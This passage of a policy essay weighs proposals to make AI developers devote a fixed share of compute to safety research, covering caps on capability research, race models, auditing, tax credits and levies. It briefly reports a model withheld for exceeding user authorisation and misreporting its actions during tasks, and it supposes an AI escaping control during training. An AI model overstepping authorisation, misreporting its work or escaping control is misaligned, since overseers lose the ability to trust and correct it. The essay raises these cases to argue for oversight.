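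A later plan from the same group, the AI Futures Project, drops the minimum for safety and caps capability research instead. Under this plan, which Dean and Larsen (2026) describe in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, companies would publish audited reports, perhaps every two weeks, on how they divide their compute. Each report would describe about 30 randomly chosen projects that the company had not counted as capability research. In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) argues that nearly any limit on AI research needs such reports, because a company could otherwise do the forbidden work on chips that nobody monitors.

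In the blog version of the plan, Larsen and Dean (2026) estimate that capping capability research at 15 percent of compute from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, by about a year. Their illustrations show capability research falling from 64 to 19 percent while other research, including safety, rises from 4 to 11 percent and customers get most of the rest. But the cap alone would not guarantee more compute for safety, because a company could comply by giving all the freed compute to customers.

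A cap still requires someone to define capability research. Dean and Larsen would include anything that makes models more capable, even if it also makes them safer. In *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) similarly would rather restrict some harmless work by mistake than allow work that speeds up AI. They note that the simplest definition would count everything an AI company does, but they reject it, partly because they think companies should be free to use the remaining compute for safety. Doubtful projects would therefore count as capability research under a cap, whereas a company under an ordinary safety minimum would have every reason to count them as safety work.

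### A share that rises or falls

Some proposals would change the share as AI improves. *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points* (ptd, 2026), a pseudonymous forum post, calls on companies to devote 25 percent of their compute to safety by the time their models score 205 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one scale, and to keep raising the share after that. When the cryptocurrency exchange Binance suffered a costly theft in 2026, the strongest public model had scored 169.

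The 25 percent figure is based on nuclear power. By ptd's reading of two sources, safety often accounts for 20 to 30 percent of the cost of building a nuclear plant. Few of the other proposals give even this much reason for their number. But most of the safety spending on a nuclear plant presumably goes to equipment, and the equivalent at an AI company would be safeguards on its products more than research.

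The score of 205 comes from a more speculative calculation. The author puts the damage from the worst nuclear accident at $700 billion and from the Binance theft at $3 billion to $6 billion, and assumes that danger doubles with every 5 points on the index. The accident was about 117 to 233 times as costly, which is about seven or eight doublings, or 34 to 39 points. Adding these to 169 gives 203 to 208. The author admits that the doubling assumption is "heavily simplified and inaccurate". The author also calls 25 percent inadequate for such powerful AI, but thinks companies might accept it, which would set a useful precedent.

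*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026), which cites both the one-third proposal and OpenAI's pledge as forerunners, presents a formal model that suggests doing almost the opposite. The model starts with a company that uses 50 percent of its compute for capability research, 45 percent for serving customers and 5 percent for safety. AI reaches the level of top human experts in 18 months, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe along the way. A regulator can move compute to safety but has to limit how much service customers lose.

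If the compute comes from customers and the safety share stays constant over time, the regulator can raise that share to 14.8 percent, which reduces the chance of catastrophe to about 58 percent. A better plan gives safety over a third of compute at first, then cuts its share in steps to 5 percent by the time AI is halfway to the expert level. This reduces the chance of catastrophe to 51 percent, and customers lose no more than they would under the constant share. In the model, early research does more good because it makes every later stage safer, and customers lose less by giving up compute early, when AI is weaker.

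Gan's percentages follow from assumptions about risk and are not forecasts. The model also assumes that most of the danger is over once AI reaches the expert level, and that a given share of compute produces the same amount of safety knowledge however many chips it represents. If safety research had to be done on the strongest models, the case for a rising share like ptd's would be stronger. Gan finds that productivity would have to more than triple over the period to reverse the advice.

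Gan's model also covers who gives up the compute, which most calls for a fixed share leave open. If customers give it up, capabilities advance on schedule. If capability researchers do, AI arrives later, which leaves more time to make it safe but makes customers wait longer for better models. Gan finds that the source involving the smaller sacrifice depends mainly on how much of the capability researchers' compute customers could use once that research was finished.

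### What the companies offered instead

The companies' own plans in 2026 relied more on testing and outside scrutiny than on spending. In September, leaders of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing an industry body to test advanced models before release, according to *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026). Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for slower progress that month. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he wrote that the company had always put a "substantial fraction" of its efforts into studying and addressing AI's risks and informing the public about them, but he gave no number.

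Two months later, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed a law based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators with access like that of employees, limits on using AI to improve AI, and pacing. The principles do not include a minimum safety budget. Amodei suggested making companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new model to help build the next one. Anthropic said it would try a 14-day wait.

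In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) welcomed the waiting period but wanted a longer one. Amodei favoured slowing down mainly by blocking models that reached certain capability levels without enough improvement in safety and security, while Lifland and his colleagues preferred to cap the compute for AI research.

### A tax credit instead of a minimum

The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation proposes a voluntary 25 percent tax credit to encourage companies to do more safety research. Haykel sets out the proposal in *AI Security Tax Incentives* and cites OpenAI's broken promise as one reason for it. Eight kinds of research would qualify, including alignment, security, data privacy and fairness. To claim the credit, a company would have to spend more on this research than it did the year before, publish its findings and keep a public plan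 for dealing with dangerous capabilities. The Treasury and the Internal Revenue Service would enforce these conditions.

The proposal is unclear about how much companies would gain. In Haykel's example, a company with $1 billion in income spends $40 million on qualifying research. A 25 percent tax credit would normally cut the company's tax bill by $10 million, but the example instead exempts $10 million of its income from tax. At the federal corporate rate of 21 percent, the company would save only $2.1 million, or about 5 percent of what it spent. That seems too little to change many decisions at a company that is short of chips.

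The credit also would not stop safety from shrinking as a share of research. If a company doubled its R&D budget from $1 billion to $2 billion and raised its safety spending from $40 million to $41 million, it would still qualify, even though safety's share had fallen from 4 percent to about 2 percent. In a fast-growing industry, a rule that spending must rise each year is much weaker than a fixed share.

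The next table compares the main schemes.

| Scheme | Share | Base | What counts | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bengio and colleagues, 2023 | at least one third | AI R&D budgets of companies and public funders | nine research areas | none proposed |
| OpenAI, 2023 | 20 percent over four years | compute secured by July 2023 | alignment of superintelligence | none |
| Lifland and colleagues, 2026 | at least 25 percent, as an example | all of a company's compute | research the company publishes | auditors and government |
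| Larsen and Dean, 2026 | no safety minimum; capability research capped at 15 percent | all of a company's compute | research with little effect on capabilities | audited reports |
| Tax credit, described by Haykel | no minimum; 25 percent credit | qualifying research spending | eight research areas | tax authorities |

### What developers spend now

Publications are the easiest thing for outsiders to count. Bengio and colleagues cited estimates that only 1 to 3 percent of AI publications were about safety, but those estimates cover the whole field, including university researchers who will never work on a frontier model.

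*How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, an online analysis from January 2026, covered 59 posts from OpenAI's blog, 86 from Anthropic's and 233 papers from Google DeepMind's index. An AI model estimated from each title the probability that the work was about safety. The author converted each estimate to a yes or no, then fitted a curve for each company to show how its share of safety work had changed.

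The share rose at OpenAI and slightly at Google DeepMind, but fell clearly at Anthropic, which has the strongest reputation for safety. The author concluded that this reputation mostly dates from around 2023, but also suggested that Anthropic may have kept up its safety research while writing more about products such as its coding tool.

The author admits that the measure's main flaw is that it counts every item equally. A blog post on a company's front page is very different from a paper in a long index, so comparing Google DeepMind with the other two is especially risky. Titles can also mislead, and companies choose what to publish, so a developer that kept its capability research secret and published all its safety work would score very well. The trends are worth knowing about, but they are poor evidence of how any company divides its money or chips.

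Anthropic published more direct evidence on 17 September 2026. It estimated that safety work used about 6 percent of its AI R&D compute from 13 to 20 July, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*. Research led by AI systems used about 12 percent. The company said it chose to report compute partly because compute is among the "most verifiable inputs" to AI research (Wheatley 2026, *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*).

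The 6 percent leaves out compute for customers, so it would be lower as a share of the company's total. Dean and Larsen imagine a company that uses 64 percent of its compute for capability research and 4 percent for other research, which is 5.9 percent of R&D compute. The company uses another 4 percent for software that monitors for misuse by customers. If that counts as safety, the company can report 8 percent of its total instead of 4.

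Anthropic would need to increase safety's share of its R&D compute more than fivefold to reach one third, though the one-third proposal was about money, and the proportion the company spends on safety staff could be larger or smaller. One week is also too short to show whether the share is rising or falling. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic says it plans to let independent evaluators monitor such figures and would expect the figures to change if developers agreed to slow down together.

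## Whether a fixed share would work for AI developers

A fixed safety share could stop careful AI developers from losing ground to careless ones, but only if it bound all the leading companies. It would be harder to define and check than the genome project's ethics share, because a lot of safety work also makes products better. A company could also meet the requirement and still release a dangerous model.

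### What a careful developer gives up

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes a simple race between teams trying to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum, µ, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Taking more precautions therefore makes a team's AI less likely to cause a disaster, but also makes the team less likely to win.

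Suppose that no team knows how capable anyone is, and one team considers cutting its safety level, s, by a small amount, ε. The cut raises its chance of winning by ε/µ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e to the team, where e is its enmity towards its rivals, from 0 if it does not mind who wins to 1 if a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The team gains εse/µ from the cut. It also loses ε/n, where n is the number of teams, because it might have won anyway and would now be more likely to cause a disaster. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the loss, at s = µ/(en). If µ and e are both 1, two teams choose a safety level of 0.5 and five teams choose 0.2, so the chance of disaster rises from 50 to 80 percent.

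A small variation on this model shows what a developer loses by spending 20 percent of its budget on safety when its rival spends 5 percent. Developers A and B each start with a random capability between 0 and 50 points and lose one point for every percent of their budget that goes to safety. The chance of disaster is 20 percent if the winner spent 5 percent on safety, and 5 percent if it spent 20 percent. These numbers are invented to make the incentives easy to see.

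When A spends 20 percent and B spends 5 percent, A starts 15 points behind. It wins only if its capability is more than 15 points higher than B's, and the chance of that is (50 − 15)² ÷ (2 × 50²), or 24.5 percent.

| Safety spending | A finishes first | A finishes first, safely | B finishes first, safely | Disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| both 5 percent | 50% | 40% | 40% | 20% |
| A 20 percent, B 5 percent | 24.5% | 23.3% | 60.4% | 16.3% |
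| both 20 percent | 50% | 47.5% | 47.5% | 5% |

If only A is careful, it roughly halves its chance of winning and lowers the chance of disaster by less than 4 percentage points. Both developers would be better off if both spent 20 percent, but then either could raise its chance of success from 47.5 to 60.4 percent by going back to 5 percent. A rule that binds both removes that temptation. Neither loses its place in the race, and the chance of disaster falls by 15 percentage points. But the rule has to cover every serious rival. If a US law bound A while B worked in another country, A would again be the only careful developer, as in the middle row of the table.

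The table assumes that each developer cares only about its own success. If A thought a safe success by B was at least 53 percent as good as its own, it would have no reason to undercut B when B was spending 20 percent. If A valued B's success at more than 82 percent of its own, it would spend 20 percent even if B stayed at 5 percent. Between those two values, each developer would prefer to match the other, so they could settle at either level of spending.

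Some company leaders talk as if they are in this middle position. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) quotes Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who said in January 2026 that he thought he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed but said it was "very hard to have an enforceable agreement". Anthropic took a similar position in its October 2026 filing to sell shares to the public. According to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the company will let evaluators work inside it whatever its rivals do, but will slow down only if the whole industry does.

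In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two firms would each stop developing a dangerous technology if the other did. Both eventually stop if each can see immediately when the other has stopped, but if they learn this too slowly, both may continue until a disaster happens. A firm that thinks its rival will never stop also has little reason to stop itself. Faster monitoring can make things worse for a while, since it lets each firm wait for the other to go first. Stopping is a much bigger step than meeting a spending rule, but the model suggests that prompt, credible reports on safety spending would help developers who are willing to match one another.

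Such reports should probably say little about how capable each company's models are. Armstrong and colleagues found, to their surprise, that teams take more risks when they know their own and their rivals' capabilities.

Whoever is behind is also most tempted to cut corners. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), people playing a simplified race responded to what their opponent had just done, and those losing were more likely to choose the unsafe option. A game is weak evidence about companies, but the Human Genome Project behaved similarly in 1998, when it feared losing to Celera and took most of its sequence from one donor. A regulator might therefore want to watch the developers in second and third place more closely than the leader.

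### How developers could offset the rule

A rule on safety spending lets companies choose what to cut to meet it. They might divert money or chips from serving customers and do as much capability research as before, or even more.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models this with three competing developers. They start with the same division of compute and the same 75 percent chance of catastrophe as in Gan's single-regulator model. Gan then raises all three developers' safety shares.

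| Required safety share | Capability research the developers choose | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50% | 75% |
| 10% | 59% | 67.5% |
| 25% | 75% | 53.6% |

The rule reduces the danger, but the developers offset part of the benefit by racing harder. Safety research makes each step less dangerous, so they have less to gain from going slowly. When the fixed share is 25 percent, they use all their remaining chips for capability research and none to serve customers.

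That last result is unrealistic because developers in the model earn nothing from customers during the race, so they lose no revenue by abandoning them. A real company that did this would soon run short of money. Real developers would therefore probably offset the rule less than Gan's model predicts. The 75 percent is also an assumption, which Gan takes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project.

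Limiting capability research directly works much better in the model. With safety still at 5 percent, the common limit that suits the developers best lowers the risk to 6 percent, but it nearly halts capability research, cutting it to 0.06 percent of compute. If the limit may delay the most advanced AI by no more than a year, the risk is 47 percent, and a 25 percent safety share with no limit on speed does almost as well.

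Gan also finds that restraint by one company achieves little. If one developer cuts its capability research to 0.06 percent, the other two cut theirs only from 50 to 35 percent, and the risk falls 27 percent as much as it would if all three were bound by the same limit.

### How much spending could be justified?

Most proposals for a safety share do not explain their percentage, but the economist Charles Jones offers a method in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (2025). He starts from the roughly $10 million that US agencies use as the value of saving one life. On that basis, avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than annual US output per person, about $85,000. Spread over ten to twenty years, that $100,000 comes to between 5 and 10 percent of income a year.

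People should only pay that much if the money would remove the risk, so Jones adds assumptions about how much spending reduces it. In his main example, AI has a 1 percent chance of killing everyone, and the danger comes in ten years. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and spending a full year's gross domestic product (GDP) would remove a quarter of it. He also counts only people alive today and assumes that someone will build the AI anyway.

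With these assumptions, the best policy is to spend 15.8 percent of GDP a year for ten years, which lowers the risk from 1 percent to 0.67 percent. To allow for uncertainty, Jones ran 10 million simulations with different values for the risk, the effectiveness of spending, the value of a life and the time available. The best level of spending averaged 8.1 percent of GDP across the simulations. It was at least 1 percent in about two-thirds of them and zero in a third.

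The best budget is zero when spending fails a simple test. In the main example, the lives that spending could save are worth about 60 percent of a year's GDP to the people living them. Multiplying 0.6 by the effectiveness of spending (0.5) and the number of years (10) gives 3, and spending is worthwhile when the result is above 1. If safety spending were five times less effective, the result would be 0.6 and the best budget would be zero.

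The best percentage depends heavily on how much safety a dollar buys. Nobody has measured that, so Jones chose a wide range of values. As spending gets more effective, the best percentage rises and then falls. It is 7.2 percent of GDP when spending a year's GDP would remove 20 percent of the removable risk, 15.8 percent when it would remove half, and 12.5 percent when it would remove 80 percent, since less money is needed by then. This is a reason to review any share regularly.

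Jones's percentages are also shares of the whole economy, so they can't be applied directly to a company's budget. One percent of US GDP is about $290 billion a year. *Independent AGI Safety Companies*, a proposal on the Effective Altruism Forum, puts private investment in AI in the United States in 2024 at $109.1 billion. The industry has grown a great deal since then, and Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic alone has compute commitments of roughly $800 billion. But even a third of those commitments would be less than Jones's 1 percent for a single year.

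Jones's calculation supports spending much more on AI safety than anyone does now, if the spending works reasonably well. It also helps explain why companies left to themselves would spend too little, since most of the people they put at risk are not their owners or customers. But it does not show that 20 percent of a developer's compute is a better share than 10 or 30 percent.

### Research that is both safe and profitable

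NHGRI could easily distinguish ethics research, such as a study of insurance law, from genome sequencing. At an AI company, safety work is much harder to separate from other development because the same work often makes a model both safer and more useful.

Companies train a model in two main stages. The model first learns to predict text, and then reinforcement learning rewards it for good answers and actions. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) says this second stage teaches models to solve science problems, write code, and be honest and harmless. A company could therefore reasonably describe a single training run as capability research, safety research or both.

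Suppose a company uses 100 units of compute for research. Of these, 70 are clearly for capabilities, 6 are clearly for safety, and 24 are for reinforcement learning that serves both purposes. It could report a safety share of 6 percent by leaving out the mixed work, 18 percent by counting half of it, or 30 percent by counting it all. If the required minimum were 25 percent, the company would count all the mixed work and comply without changing its experiments.

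Stricter rules on counting would help, but companies would still prefer the safety work that costs them least. Customers will pay for a model that follows instructions reliably, keeps their data private and resists hackers. They are less likely to pay for research on whether a future model might deceive its developers. In the two-developer example, work that customers pay for loses a company few or no points, so a broad spending rule would mostly increase that work. Haykel's tax credit would have the same problem, because its eight categories include "Human-AI Collaboration", which could describe much ordinary product design.

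A regulator could count only research that a company would not have done anyway, but it would have to guess what that was. It could instead publish a narrow list of subjects and update it as models changed. This would make relabelling harder, but researchers would have trouble getting resources for good ideas that were not on the list.

### Money, people, chips and AI labour

Even with a clear definition, a company's safety share depends on what the regulator measures. NHGRI's share in 1998 ranged from 3.8 to 5.0 percent depending on the base, although all the amounts were in dollars.

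Money is the broadest measure, since it covers salaries, chips and outside contracts, and companies already have auditors for their accounts. But a company that owns its chips has to decide what to charge its safety team for using them. The same experiments will look expensive if it charges what customers would pay, and cheap if it charges only for electricity and wear.

Counting staff is simpler, but it only shows whether a company has hired safety researchers, not whether they have enough chips to do their work. A shortage of chips was the main complaint of OpenAI's superalignment team.

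Headcounts are also becoming less useful because AI systems now do part of the research. Anthropic estimated in September 2026 that its Claude models had led 26 percent of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1 percent in February. People supervised the work, and the estimate relied on ratings by the company's own models. If a company assigns 20 percent of its researchers to safety, but its AI systems lead 26 percent of all research and work only on capabilities, safety's share of the total is 20 percent of the remaining 74 percent, or about 15 percent. If the AI systems led half of the research, safety's share would fall to 10 percent, even with the same researchers assigned to it.

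A regulator could try to measure AI labour directly, but there is no obvious unit. An AI system can do in an hour what would take a person a week, and much of that work may be worthless. For now, the companies that rate this work have an interest in the result.

Compute includes AI labour, because AI systems run on chips. Machines can also record compute automatically. Dean and Larsen propose that companies log every job on their chips, including how long it ran, what type of chip it ran on, who started it, and which model and data it used. Officials would still have to convert hours on old and new chips into a common unit.

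Dean and Larsen think basic logging would be too easy to cheat, but that extra checks could limit the error to about 6 percent even if a company tried hard to mislead. That would be accurate enough to enforce a large cut in capability research, such as from two-thirds of a company's compute to a fifth. But it may be too rough to enforce a minimum for safety research. Anthropic's safety work used only about 6 percent of its research compute in July, so an error of six percentage points would be as large as that entire share.

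Compute is probably the best single measure, but it doesn't count salaries, and some useful safety work needs few chips. If companies also had to report staff and spending, they would find it harder to meet a compute target with low-effort or pointless experiments.

### Who would check?

NHGRI obeyed a minimum that carried no penalty, partly because it needed Congress to approve its budget every year. A private company has no such reason to keep legislators happy, so a law on safety spending would need penalties. The law could make a company pay any shortfall to outside researchers. If the required share were 25 percent and a company spent only 18 percent, it would owe the missing 7 percent and gain nothing by underspending.

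The companies have already accepted some outside checks. In late September 2026, the heads of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and the chip maker Nvidia, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Gan, each company promised to monitor its models, have an internal team test the controls, hire an independent auditor or evaluator, and put an independent board committee in charge of the results. The accord is voluntary, has no penalties and does not require companies to publish the auditors' findings. It also sets no minimum for safety spending, but the same auditors could check whether companies met one.

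Outside evaluators have also started working inside companies. In October 2026 Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six staff from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, access similar to that of employees. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR's researchers had found most informative. The company said it wanted to remove information that could help other developers.

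A safety percentage would be easier to publish, since Anthropic has already released one without revealing much. But if someone challenged it, an auditor would have to look at what the company was training and why to decide whether a training run counted as safety, and companies want to keep those details secret. The public would then have to trust the auditor. METR had the right to say that Anthropic had removed evidence and whether METR's findings depended on that evidence, and auditors of a safety share would need the same right.

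Companies that agreed on a share among themselves could also face legal trouble. On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. According to the Associated Press's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026), they alleged that company leaders' public support for slowing down amounted to an unlawful agreement between competitors. Even talking about restraint therefore carries some legal risk.

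An agreement on safety spending would be easier to defend than one on prices. Gan notes that, under Justice Department guidance, qualifying joint work on standards gets a "rule of reason" test, which weighs an agreement's benefits against its harm to competition. But if companies took the compute for safety from what they use to serve customers, those customers might face higher prices or slower service, and could argue that this was the agreement's purpose. Congress could avoid most of the problem by setting the share, since companies would then be following a law rather than an agreement with each other. A law would also make it easier to include companies that refused to join a voluntary agreement.

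### A share, a gate or a levy

A minimum share guarantees resources for safety research whether or not the research succeeds. A gate instead makes a company wait until it meets a condition, but lets the company decide how much to spend on meeting it.

OpenAI used a gate of its own in September 2026, when it decided not to release its GPT-6.1 Astra model. The company said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, according to *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026). *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that the model did worse than the previous one in two tests, one of staying within what the user had authorised and one of truthfully reporting what it had done during a task. OpenAI had been expected to add the model to ChatGPT and its coding product the following month.

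A spending rule could not have had this effect. OpenAI could have devoted a third of its compute to safety, found the same problems and released the model anyway. But someone had to develop the tests that the model failed, and steady funding for safety research makes good tests more likely.

Gates can also fail under commercial pressure. Haykel cites reports that OpenAI rushed its safety tests of GPT-4o in 2024 to launch it ahead of competitors. An internal analysis after the launch found that the model exceeded the company's own limit for harmful persuasion. In both 2024 and 2026, OpenAI set the standard and judged whether it had met it. Its 2026 decision was more cautious, but outsiders could not have required it.

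Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed that AI developers adopt common limits, based partly on how well their models predict text after the first stage of training. Each company would promise not to cross a limit until it was good enough at understanding and monitoring its models. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, welcomed the idea but thought this measure had drawbacks as a limit. It doesn't cover reinforcement learning, so a company could keep making a model more capable in the second stage of training without crossing the limit.

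Governments could also impose a levy, which would take money from developers and give it to outside researchers. Jones asks whether to tax the chips used for AI and spend the revenue on safety research. A levy of 1 percent on Anthropic's roughly $800 billion of compute commitments would raise $8 billion, or $800 million a year if spread over ten years. *Independent AGI Safety Companies* puts all public and philanthropic spending on safety research in the tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars a year.

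| | Minimum share | Gate | Levy |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it requires | spending on safety inside the company | meeting a condition before training or release | payment to outside researchers |
| Who chooses the research | the company | the company | an outside funder |
| Easiest way around it | relabel other work | weaken or rush the tests | move chips beyond the tax |
| Can it stop a release? | no | yes | no |

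The genome project's ethics programme was closer to a levy than to the safety share that OpenAI promised, because NHGRI gave most of the money to university researchers instead of telling its sequencing laboratories to spend 5 percent of their grants on ethics. A levy on AI companies would give safety researchers similar independence. It would also make it much harder for a company to relabel other work as safety research, because the company would not decide which projects counted.

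Many safety researchers need a lot of compute and access to the most advanced models, whereas a legal scholar could study genetic discrimination without a sequencing machine. A levy can pay for compute but cannot make a company share an unreleased model. It might also raise money faster than good researchers could use it. *Independent AGI Safety Companies* proposes new government-funded organisations that would build safety tools and could block unsafe releases, but concedes that they would have to compete with the developers for scarce staff.

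These policies would work better together. A levy could pay outsiders to design the tests for a gate, and a minimum share would ensure that companies had people working on the problems the tests revealed.

### Steady money without authority

Predictability is a good reason to have a fixed share. Safety researchers could start projects that take several years without having to argue for chips every quarter. Universities could train people for jobs they expected to exist. The ethics programme built up its own field this way. If the share were calculated from a company's current compute, safety research would also grow automatically with the company.

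A single percentage is also easy to remember and easy for journalists and legislators to ask about. Such attention probably helped keep DOE to its 3 percent, and it meant that people noticed when OpenAI fell short of its 20 percent.

However, a minimum can become a maximum. NHGRI spent almost exactly 5 percent of its extramural budget on ethics in six out of seven years, even while the legal problems it was studying remained unsolved. An AI company might likewise spend only the 25 percent a rule required and cite its compliance when asked to do more. This risk is less serious while companies are far below the proposed minimum, as Anthropic seems to be, but it would grow if safety problems got harder as models improved and legislators were slow to raise the minimum.

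Safety researchers' lack of authority is a bigger problem. The ELSI Working Group fell apart while the budget for ethics kept growing. An AI company could similarly hire hundreds of safety researchers, give them plenty of chips and ignore what they found. It would help if the law also required executives to respond in writing to serious warnings, and let safety staff take unresolved warnings to an outside regulator. Neither step would cost much, and without them a larger budget might produce better reports about dangers without requiring anyone to fix them.

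### Where the genome comparison breaks down

The ethics share offers some guidance for AI. It shows that an organisation can keep a spending promise during a race, and that how useful the promise is depends on its details. But the genome project gave up one of its consent rules, the 10 percent limit on each donor's DNA, when keeping to it would have meant a long delay. AI companies, too, are likely to find safety spending easier to accept than a rule that could hold back a product.

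The differences are larger, and most of them make the AI case harder.

| | Genome project | AI developers |
|---|---|---|
| Who would have to comply | two public agencies, but not Celera | private companies like Celera |
| Legal force | a minimum in law for NHGRI | no minimum share so far |
| Size of the share | 3 to 5 percent | often 20 percent or more |
| Effect on the main work | very little | takes chips from products or capability research |
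| Likely source of harm | insurers, employers and others who use the results | users, or the AI system itself |
| When harm could happen | mostly years later | possibly during development |

NHGRI's record shows how a public agency behaved under a legal minimum, but it reveals almost nothing about how a company would, because Celera, the only company in the race, was not subject to one. Celera had investors to satisfy and did not depend on Congress for its budget, so it might well have looked for ways around a 5 percent rule.

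The ethics share also barely slowed the genome project, since spending all of it on sequencing would have saved a month or two at most. A safety share that reserved 25 percent of an AI company's chips would leave fewer for serving customers and building its next model. Executives would have a much stronger reason to evade it, so we should not expect it to survive as easily as the ethics share did.

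ELSI researchers were mostly trying to protect people from what others might do with genetic information. No one lost a job or health insurance merely because scientists had sequenced a gene, so there was still time to pass laws after the sequencing was finished. Congress did not ban genetic discrimination by employers and health insurers until 2008, five years after the project ended. The delay left people unprotected, but the law could still protect people once it passed.

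Some AI harms would allow a similar delay. If employers use AI to screen job applicants unfairly, legislators can still step in after the product is on sale. But if an advanced system escaped its developer's control during training or testing, a law passed five years later would be too late. The ELSI programme's quickest documented result, guidance on inherited cancer, took three years from the call for proposals to publication. In Gan's main scenario, racing developers need only 18 months to go from AI that can automate software engineering for AI research to AI that outperforms human scientists in every field. Safety researchers inside a company can work faster than ELSI scholars did, because they can test an idea on a model the same day. Even so, a budget that starts to grow only once the danger is obvious may not produce results in time.
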